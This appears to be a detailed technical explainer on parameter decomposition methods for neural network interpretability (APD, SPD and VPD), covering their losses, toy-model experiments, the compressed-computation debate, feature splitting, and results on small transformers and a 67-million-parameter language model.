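Training can't minimize this length directly, because the number of active components and their ranks change in jumps and so provide no gradient to follow. APD replaces the three criteria with three losses that change smoothly. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_i \Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

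For minimality, APD first estimates how much each component matters on a given input. Removing every combination of components would take far too many forward passes, so APD uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. The attribution of component $c$ is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

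where $f_o$ is the $o$-th of the network's $d$ outputs. Take a single neuron with weights $(2, 1)$ and the input $(1, 0)$. Its output is 2, and the gradients for its two weights are 1 and 0. A component that contains $(2, 0)$ gets an attribution of 2, and a component that contains $(0, 1)$ gets 0. That is correct, since the second weight multiplies an input of zero.

Gradients only describe small changes and can be badly wrong about large ones. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, so the softmax assigns 99.995 per cent of the attention to the first. Removing the component that produced the 10 would cut this to 50 per cent. But the softmax is almost flat near a score of 10, so the gradient estimate is a drop of less than 0.05 percentage points. Braun and colleagues expected to need better attributions for such cases.

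APD then keeps the components with the highest attributions, adds them up and runs the network again with only those weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\Big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\ f\big(x \,\big|\, \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x) P_c\big)\Big)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the selected components and 0 for the rest, and $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Training changes the selected components so that they reproduce the original output on their own. In some experiments, the selected components also had to reproduce some of the hidden activations, because they could otherwise learn to produce the right output through a different computation from the original network's.

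APD fixes the total number of components it selects for a batch of inputs, so a complex input can receive more of them than a simple one. In the pentagon experiment, most inputs had no active feature, and APD selected 432 components for every 2,048 inputs.

The simplicity loss uses singular values. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero, and APD replaces this count with a sum of powers:

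$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$. The inner sum is a power of the Schatten norm. With $p$ below 1, it favours a few large singular values over many small ones. At $p = 0.9$, which most of the experiments used, a component with singular values 1 and 0 scores 1, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1.07. To avoid calculating singular values at every training step, APD stores each component as a sum of rank-one pieces and penalizes the sizes of those pieces.

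The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$, and the researcher sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Braun and colleagues did not decompose the biases and kept them active for every input.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, shows what these losses should find. In an idealized version, the columns of $W$ are five arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart:

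$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the bias be −0.31 for every feature, and let feature 1 be on at strength 1. The table compares the full matrix with a copy in which every column except column 1 is zero.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bias, all five columns | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
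| Before the bias, column 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, all five columns | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, column 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two outputs are identical, because the bias and ReLU remove everything that the other four columns contribute. The same is true at any strength between 0 and 1, since the interference never exceeds 0.31. By symmetry, each of the other features also needs only its own column, so the five single-column matrices meet all three criteria.

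SVD gives at most two pieces here, because the pieces must write in perpendicular directions in a plane. One possible pair is the first and second rows of $W$. Restoring feature 2 takes both pieces. If feature 2 is on and only the first-row piece remains, the values before the bias are 0.31, 0.10, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.10, and the largest belongs to feature 1.

The five columns also give the shortest description. At 8 bits per influence, an input with only feature 2 active takes 10.3 bits to describe with the columns, 18 with the two SVD pieces and 16 with the undivided matrix.

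On a trained network with five features and two dimensions, APD found components close to these columns. Braun and colleagues compared each column with its best-matching component. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, so the directions were almost exactly right. The average ratio of the lengths was 0.893, so the components were about 11 per cent too short on average. For a network with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average cosine similarity was 0.996 and the average length ratio was 0.935.

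The components still summed to $W$, so whatever was missing from one had to be in the others. Braun and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage comes from a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses, made worse by interference. The idealized pentagon shows how that could happen. When features 1 and 3 are both fully on, the full network mistakenly outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is off, and 0 for everything else. With only columns 1 and 3, every output is 0. The minimality loss rewards components for matching the full network's output, including its mistakes, so it falls if components 1 and 3 contain a little of column 2. The faithfulness loss then requires component 2 to contain less of that column. The simplicity loss also falls when an active component gets shorter.

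The smaller shrinkage in the larger network fits this explanation, because interference should be milder in 10 dimensions, but this is weak evidence because the two runs also used different loss weights. The small network was also hard to decompose. Training was brittle, and APD succeeded only after Braun and colleagues computed the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the original network. This change didn't help elsewhere.

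### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

The pentagon network stores more features than it has dimensions. Braun and colleagues also wanted a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, which they called compressed computation. Their network has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each zero 99 per cent of the time, and should output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. A fixed random embedding turns the inputs into directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The residual stream carries the $x_i$ part to the output, while a single layer of 50 neurons has to supply the 100 ReLU functions. The trained network spread each function over several neurons and treated all 100 inputs about equally, rather than using the obvious strategy of giving 50 functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest.

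APD decomposed only the weights into and out of the 50 neurons. It started with 130 components, more than the 100 functions, because some components stop responding to any input during training. For each function, it found a component that used largely the same neurons as the original network did.

Braun and colleagues then tested these components by ablation. They switched on one input and removed a random half of the components, and repeated this 10,000 times. The output barely changed if that input's component remained, but changed a lot if it was removed. This result also supports parameter linearity, at least in this small network.

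The separation was imperfect. Some components also did part of a second function, so removing them caused errors when that function's input was active. Other functions were divided among several components. Much of this comes from the selection step. On average one input was active at a time, but APD selected 1.28 components per example, so it often selected one that wasn't needed. When Braun and colleagues lowered the number to 1, fewer functions were divided, but more components took on two whole functions. Limiting components to rank one in each layer largely solved both problems. APD's successor uses rank-one pieces throughout. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how it learns the importance of each piece instead of selecting a fixed number of them.

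The two-layer version, with 25 neurons in each layer, tested whether components can span layers. APD again found components for single functions, and these used neurons in both layers. More components handled two functions than in the one-layer network.

Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand, so they knew exactly which weights belonged together. The network computed four curves and had a separate on-off input for each. Each curve used its own ten neurons, typically spread over two layers. APD assigned most of the weights to the right component but some to the wrong one. This result came from the best of many runs, and small changes in the settings led to very different results.

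### Was the network really computing 100 functions?

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues later argued that the compressed-computation network, which had seemed to compute in superposition, probably doesn't. They published the argument as a LessWrong post in June 2025 and then as a paper, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026). One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, was also a main contributor to APD.

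The argument that the network computes more than 50 functions was based on its error. If a network always outputs 0 for a function, its squared error on that function averages 1/6, because the correct ReLU value is 0 for the half of inputs that are negative and its square averages 1/3 for the rest. A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and outputs 0 for the other 50 therefore has an average error of 0.0833 per function. The trained network's error was lower than this.

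Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the embedding. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, and two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size. The residual stream therefore returns each input together with small amounts of the others, and the neurons have to correct for this. Training the original network is mathematically equivalent to training the 50 neurons alone on the target

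$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where $M$ contains the unwanted overlaps with their signs reversed.

The advantage depended on $M$. With $M$ set to zero, the trained network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. The error fell as the entries of $M$ grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. A network that had already learned the supposed solution lost its advantage as soon as training continued without $M$. Its neurons also mostly read and wrote in the 50 directions where $M$ is strongest. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network operates, but together these results are strong evidence that its advantage comes from the mixing term.

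Braun and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They chose the term "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network might differ from one that computes in superposition. A network that computes in superposition shares its neurons among more functions than it has neurons, which causes some interference.

If the neurons are largely fitting a linear mixture of all the inputs, one component per function may not be the correct decomposition, and the experiment no longer has a known right answer. That matters because APD often needed extensive tuning to reach the answer its designers expected. The objection does not affect the pentagon results, and the ablation tests on the 100 functions still show that the components account for the trained network's behaviour, whatever the reason it learned those weights. The same doubt applies to the two-layer network, which uses the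 same kind of embedding and the same task, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only one layer. That network still shows that APD can build a component out of weights from two layers.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a better test in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection and trained the 50 neurons to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalizes large errors more. Suppose one network ignores one of two functions and has errors of 1 and 0, while another computes both roughly and has an error of 0.8 on each. The first network has the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth power (0.41 against 0.5). Training on the fourth power therefore favours computing both functions roughly over ignoring one.

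The resulting network handled all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. The best alternative without superposition had a loss about 26 times higher. When the researchers moved one function's activation values onto another function's neurons, the network's strongest output was always the function those neurons belonged to. The set of neurons therefore identifies the function, which gives a decomposition method a definite target to recover. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and its successor on the network, but had not done so by July 2026.

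### Feature splitting

The features that sparse autoencoders and transcoders find depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature tends to split into several narrower ones. This effect, called feature splitting, makes it hard to say how many parts a network has.

Braun and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition avoids the problem, with the example of a layer that only applies one $d$-dimensional linear map. The simplest case is a layer that copies two numbers, so its weight matrix is the $2 \times 2$ identity. A transcoder with four features, one for each direction along each axis, can reproduce any input. For an input of length 1 at 45 degrees, it needs two features at strength 0.71 each, which gives a sparsity penalty proportional to 1.41. With eight features, spaced 45 degrees apart, it needs only one, and the penalty is proportional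 to 1. With 360 evenly spaced features, a single one reproduces any input to within 1 per cent. The transcoder keeps improving as features are added, although the layer performs only one operation.

APD's components must sum to the weights, which prevents it from splitting a map into a separate component for each input direction. Suppose the weights are the two-dimensional identity and APD uses one rank-one component for each of four lines, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Each component projects the input onto its line. The four projections sum to twice the identity, so each must be halved. The 45-degree component then returns only half of a 45-degree input, and the components at 0 and 90 degrees must supply the rest. Because that input needs three components, a single rank-two component, the identity itself, would be better.

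A fifth component could restore the total without halving the others by subtracting the identity once. Parameter faithfulness alone doesn't rule out this kind of correction, which the hundredth component also makes in the example with the expert networks. But the fifth component would affect the output on every input, so it would always receive a high attribution and APD would have to count it as active. The argument against feature splitting therefore requires both that the components sum to the weights and that the unselected ones are unnecessary.

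Later experiments with APD's successors support the argument. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports a test on a pentagon network with an extra layer that copies the two hidden numbers. The method could use 20 rank-one pieces for that layer, but all but two had negligible weights. Those two summed to the identity, which has rank two and so needs at least two such pieces. In the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces however many it was allowed, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. A stable count removes one arbitrary choice, though it doesn't prove that these pieces are the right ones. In APD itself, the researcher still influences the level of detail through $\alpha$.

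Braun and colleagues also use this argument to suggest a definition of "feature". A network's mechanisms are the steps in its algorithm, and a feature is a property of the input that activates one of them. By this definition, a network has a "cat or car" feature only if one of its mechanisms handles cats and cars together. The definition is useful because it doesn't depend on which concepts people find natural, but it is only as reliable as the method used to find the mechanisms.

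### The claim about other architectures

Braun and colleagues claim that their method can "in theory" decompose any architecture without adaptation, including attention layers, recurrent networks, convolutional networks and state space models.

The losses partly support this claim. The faithfulness loss treats the weights as a plain list. The attributions only require the network's outputs to have gradients, and the minimality loss only requires running the network with different weights. APD also runs the network's original nonlinearities, whereas a transcoder must approximate them with its own, which is difficult for a softmax. Only the simplicity loss depends on the network's structure. It uses the ranks of individual matrices, so it slightly favours components that span fewer layers.

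In January 2025, this argument was based on the form of the method, and no experiments supported it. Every network that Braun and colleagues decomposed was a small stack of fully connected layers with ReLU, without attention, convolution or recurrence. Their worry about the softmax suggests that the attribution step might need changes to work on attention. Each component can also take as much memory as the whole network, which is one reason APD took so many computing resources to run.

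## How was parameter decomposition extended to transformers?

Researchers extended parameter decomposition to transformers by changing how they decide which parts a network needs on a given input. APD used gradients, which can be very inaccurate for a softmax, and its components took too much memory for a language model. Later methods use smaller parts and test which ones are needed by ablating them, first at random and then in the most damaging combinations an optimiser can find. By April 2026, researchers had applied the approach to a small but complete language model.

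### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) in a June 2025 paper of the same name. They wanted to address problems with APD's memory use and gradients, and to avoid having to choose how many components an input uses, since nobody knows that number for a language model.

SPD splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

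$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent is a column $U_c$ multiplied by a row $V_c^\top$, so storing it takes one number for each row of the matrix and one for each column. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, that is 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Storing an unrestricted matrix of that size takes 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 numbers, over 600 times as many, and an APD component can need a full set of entries for every matrix in the network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so SPD can still represent the five columns of the pentagon network. However, SPD splits a mechanism that has a rank above one, or that spans several matrices, into multiple subcomponents that the researcher then has to group together.

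For each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance $g$, a value from 0 to 1 that sets how far the subcomponent must stay on. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1. If $g$ is 0.6, the mask can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and if $g$ is 0, anything from 0 to 1. SPD adds up the masked subcomponents, runs the network with the resulting weights and compares the output with the original.

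When only feature 1 is on in the idealized pentagon network, the other four columns don't affect the output, so their importance can be 0. The network applies the matrix twice, so halving column 1 reduces the value before the bias from 1 to 0.25 and the output from 0.69 to 0. Column 1 therefore needs an importance close to 1.

Measuring these importances directly would take far too many forward passes, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its importance. The predictor's only input is the dot product of the layer's activations with $V_c$. Training balances four losses. The first trains the subcomponents to sum to the original weights. The next two compare the masked network's output with the original network's, one with masks in all the matrices at once and the other with masks in one matrix at a time. The last adds up $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents, which pushes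 every importance towards zero. Without it, the predictors could output 1 for every subcomponent. The researcher still has to set the strength of each loss, but no longer has to set the number of active parts.

This penalty is harder to exploit than the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder. If both use $p = 2$, an autoencoder can lower its penalty from 1 to 0.5 by replacing one feature at strength 1 with two identical features at strength 0.5. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent into two halves, the network still needs each half in full, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2.

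SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks, without the shrinkage APD had produced. It also succeeded on two harder networks that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found unmanageable with APD. One was the pentagon network with an extra copying layer, and the other was a deeper version of the network that spreads functions over layers. None of these networks was a transformer, and the researchers already knew which subcomponents belonged together.

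### A two-layer induction model

In a transformer, a part's importance can depend on other tokens. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith give the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. The second "bank" probably matters more for predicting the word after "manager". But both can produce the same dot product with $V_c$, in which case SPD's predictor would have to give them the same importance. Christensen and Riggs Smith therefore put a small attention layer before the predictors so the predictors could take the rest of the text into account. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from 9 steps per second to 6.

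They tested the change on a model with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. In each training sequence, a special marker token appeared twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that had followed the first marker. It could do this only by induction. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token after the first marker and copies its identity.

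SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents in each matrix but used very few:

| Matrix | Where the model mainly needed it | Subcomponents in use |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | Token after the first marker | 1 |
| First-layer key | First marker | 1 |
| First-layer value | First marker | 1 |
| Second-layer query | Final marker | 1 |
| Second-layer key | Token after the first marker | 1 |
| Second-layer value | Token after the first marker | 11, about 5 at a time |

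This is the expected circuit. The last row also makes sense, because a single direction is enough to mark a position, but the second-layer value matrix has to convey which of 128 possible tokens to predict. Christensen and Riggs Smith also found that the first-layer key matches each token with the position after it. When they removed the position information from the query, the attention from the token to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

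With only the important subcomponents on, the network's output was almost identical to the original's. Its attention patterns were also close to the original's in the second layer, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but not in the first, where the divergence was 0.385. Some of this mismatch may be harmless, because the loss counted only the final prediction, which doesn't depend on where most positions attend in the first layer, and a position with no active query subcomponent attends equally to everything. But Christensen and Riggs Smith did not trace the mismatch to particular positions, so it is unclear whether the decomposition preserved the first step of the algorithm. The experiment does show that matching the output does not guarantee a match inside the network.

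### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Riggs Smith also applied SPD to a real language model, GPT-2 small, but used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf.

Two sentences leave most of the model's capacity unused, so training the decomposition could create a new shortcut in the unused parts, such as a subcomponent in the last layer that directly outputs "golf". To prevent this, the researchers added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced at each step and the original weights left in the others. A shortcut then can't depend on the other decomposed layers, and may conflict with the original weights.

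The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing these directions from the original model sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on other facts. For Bryant, the largest effect came from removing one direction for his first name and one for his last. The edit worked only from athlete to sport. The model still completed a sentence about the most famous athlete in golf with "Tiger Woods".

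So the directions do matter for these facts. The experiment provides little evidence about the rest of GPT-2, because a subcomponent that is active in only one of two sentences might be active in thousands of others. It also used a simpler importance predictor without the new attention layer, so it did not test that layer on a real language model.

### Parts that cancel each other

A more serious problem with SPD is that random masks can miss combinations of ablations that ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately searched for such masks on decompositions trained only with random masks, and found some that made the output worse than random. They built their successor to SPD, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), around that search.

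For example, suppose part A raises a token's score by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly confirm that both are unimportant. But switching off only one changes the score by 5, so a correct description has to include both.

Random masks would detect this pair, because they rarely weaken A and B by the same amount. They work much less well with many small parts. With 100 parts, half of which raise the score by 1 and half of which lower it by 1, random masks typically change the total by about 3, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the parts that lower the score changes it by 50, but random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

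Bushnaq and colleagues demand that the output survive every combination because they want explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the network. Suppose the parts in a set $S_1$ explain how the network closes a bracket in text $x_1$, and the parts in $S_2$ explain how it chooses a pronoun in another text. If the first explanation is right, turning on the parts from $S_2$ as well should make no difference to the bracket:

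$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1} P_c\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_c\Big)$$

Like the 99 expert networks, a lookup table with one made-up part per training text fails this test, because the part made for one text would interfere with the others.

### Searching for the worst masks

VPD keeps SPD's random masks and adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r$ to increase the difference between the masked network's output and the original's. The adversary can't mask a subcomponent with an importance of 1, but it can mask one with an importance of 0 by any amount. Meanwhile, training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep the difference small.

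An adversary without limits would be too strict. The 100 small parts could be mechanisms in superposition that the network isn't using on this input, each adding a little interference. Their interference normally cancels, and a good description should be able to leave them out. But an adversary that can choose the masks separately for every input can keep the positive interference and remove the rest, so every such mechanism would count as important.

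Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make it hard for the adversary to fit its masks to a single text. During training, the adversary keeps its values of $r$ from one batch of texts to the next and improves them by three steps on each batch. During evaluation, it starts afresh and must use the same values for every text in a batch. Sharing values across texts should direct the adversary towards faults that affect many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

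### The frequency penalty and the full loss

Limiting each subcomponent to rank one does not guarantee that it belongs to only one mechanism. If two unrelated mechanisms write in the same direction, their sum still has rank one:

$$U V_A^\top + U V_B^\top = U\,(V_A + V_B)^\top$$

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to serve two unrelated functions depending on whether its dot product with the activations was positive or negative. SPD's importance penalty does not favor separating the two, because a merged subcomponent needed at eight positions incurs the same total penalty as two subcomponents needed at four positions each.

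VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

where $s_c$ is the sum of $|g|^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over all positions in a batch, and $N$ is the number of positions. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is simply the number of uses. Ignoring the factor $1/N$, the merged subcomponent costs $8\log_2 9 = 25.4$, whereas the separate ones cost $2 \times 4\log_2 5 = 18.6$. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mainly by trial and error. They also argue that a subcomponent the network uses more often needs more precise weights, and therefore a longer description.

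VPD also treats any difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as an additional part, with an importance fixed at 0. This makes the parts sum exactly to the original weights. The remainder can have any rank and could hide a complicated computation, so the random masks and the adversary can also switch it off, and a further loss keeps its entries small. The full loss has five terms, here with the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model:

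$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes under the adversary's masks and under random masks. The remainder loss has such a large weight because it is an average of very small squared numbers and is only about 0.0000024 at the end of training.

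A single transformer now predicts all the importances from the activations entering every weight matrix at every position. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model they decomposed.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the 24 weight matrices of their four-layer language model 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use at the end of training. (Their feature-splitting test defined "in use" differently and gave 6,500 to 7,000.) On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each token position, or 2.1 per cent of those in use. The first layer had 3,709 subcomponents in use, while the second had only 848.

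To measure how much of the model's ability the subcomponents captured, they left out the remainder and tested the model on new text. Besides the loss, they reported the share of the original training after which the model had been equally good, which they call pretraining compute recovered:

| Weights used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
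| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses look close, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of computation. With only the subcomponents that VPD identifies as important, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through its training or earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this favourably with an earlier result, in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder reduced its performance to that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of the compute, but the two models are too different for the comparison to mean much.

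A bigger weakness is that VPD meets its own requirement only against a fairly weak adversary. After the adversary had searched for damaging masks for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts destroys the output. Some of the damage may come from the harmless kind of interference, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

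VPD's subcomponents also vary between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, a subcomponent and its best match in another run had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. The write directions alone scored 0.48 and the read directions 0.52. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on their write directions, but transcoders trained on the model's final output, like VPD, scored 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two researchers could correctly decompose the same model into different subcomponents, which would make it harder to compare the subcomponents of two different models.

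### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD's active subcomponents or transcoders. With the same number of active parts, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders did, whichever of three methods they used to count those parts. But the comparison favoured VPD, because VPD was trained to minimize changes in the model's output, whereas the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

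VPD's lead disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's output too. With 16 active features per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

The retrained transcoders had another problem, which depended on what they received as input. When transcoders replace several layers at once, each can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained in one setting did badly in the other:

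| Method | Increase in loss with original inputs | Increase in loss with inputs containing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs containing errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for each other's errors, which the original layers don't do. VPD is stable partly because its training ablates different parts in different matrices at every step. The results suggest that VPD's descriptions depend less on the conditions of training than the transcoders' do, but they don't show that VPD's descriptions are shorter.

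Bushnaq and colleagues tested how easy VPD's subcomponents were to interpret, compared with transcoder features. They gave a language model several texts in which a subcomponent or feature was active and one in which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoders' features when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than with the features of transcoders trained on the output.

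### One attention behaviour across several heads

VPD can split an attention layer without splitting it into heads. The model's query matrix stacks the matrices of its six heads on top of one another, and so does its key matrix. A query subcomponent therefore reads one direction in the residual stream and can write to all six heads. Leaving out scaling and the adjustment for position, the attention score of head $h$ between tokens $i$ and $j$ is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

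$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c}\cdot x_i)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c}\cdot U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x_j)$$

Only the middle factor depends on the head, so researchers can see how much each pair contributes to each head.

One head in the second layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, whereas researchers would normally attribute it to the head itself and call it a previous-token head. The model needed each of the two subcomponents on more than 96 per cent of tokens. The pair had its largest weights in that head but also raised attention to recent tokens in other heads. Removing the query subcomponent strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

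This is good evidence that the heads share a mechanism for attending to recent tokens. It is probably not the confirmed example Luger and colleagues were looking for, because one of the heads is recognisable on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues also found weak signs that the heads read different information from the recent tokens. Sharing the mechanism may let the layer move more information than one head could.

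The same query subcomponent also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, together with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Some heads attend to a boundary a few tokens back, and one attends much further back. By contrast, a pair that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" had nearly all its effect in one head, with a little in a second.

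### What plain ablation leaves out of a circuit

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced single predictions through the whole model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction with everything else switched off, and found a set of six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. On their own, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did.

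These six subcomponents can produce the right word, but they aren't the full circuit because they can't suppress competing predictions from the rest of the model. When an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues searched again with the adversary present and needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" against the adversary was then 0.443. They did not try to explain all 150. They argue that the same problem probably affects much of the earlier research on circuits, in which researchers test a proposed circuit by removing everything outside it.

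The corresponding search for "The prince lost" also ended with six subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the text contradicts it.

These circuits consist of separate subcomponents, each in a single matrix, whereas APD aimed to find whole mechanisms. VPD includes a procedure that groups subcomponents when grouping them shortens the description, much as APD's length criterion would. In one group, subcomponents from two attention layers are active on left angle brackets. However, the procedure only checks which subcomponents the model needs at the same token position, so it could miss an induction mechanism, where the query and the key act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the procedure carefully and rarely used the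 groups.

### Editing the model by hand

Because VPD's subcomponents are pieces of the model's weights, a researcher can edit the model by changing one. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction $U_c$ with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o", and left its read direction unchanged. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces (":o"). The edit relied on the model's own ability to recognise an emoticon, since always putting "o" after a colon would have ruined ordinary text.

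They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. They trained LoRA to produce the same emoticons and leave the surrounding text alone. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the example is a favourable one. They suggest such edits could be useful when there is little labelled training data, or when a researcher wants to know exactly what has changed.

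## Where does the architecture come back into parameter decomposition?

A parameter decomposition can split any list of weights, but the researcher still has to decide where in the input to switch parts off, which weights to split, and what to count as one matrix. The architecture affects all of these choices. It also affects how large a part appears to be, so two networks that compute the same function can get different descriptions.

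### Switching parts at each position

The inputs to APD's toy networks have no positions, so a component is either active for the whole input or inactive. In its post announcing APD, Apollo Research expected the method to carry over fairly easily to any architecture based on matrix multiplications. The only change it foresaw was that different components might have to be active at different positions, such as tokens in a text or image coordinates in a convolutional network. It had not yet built or tested such a version.

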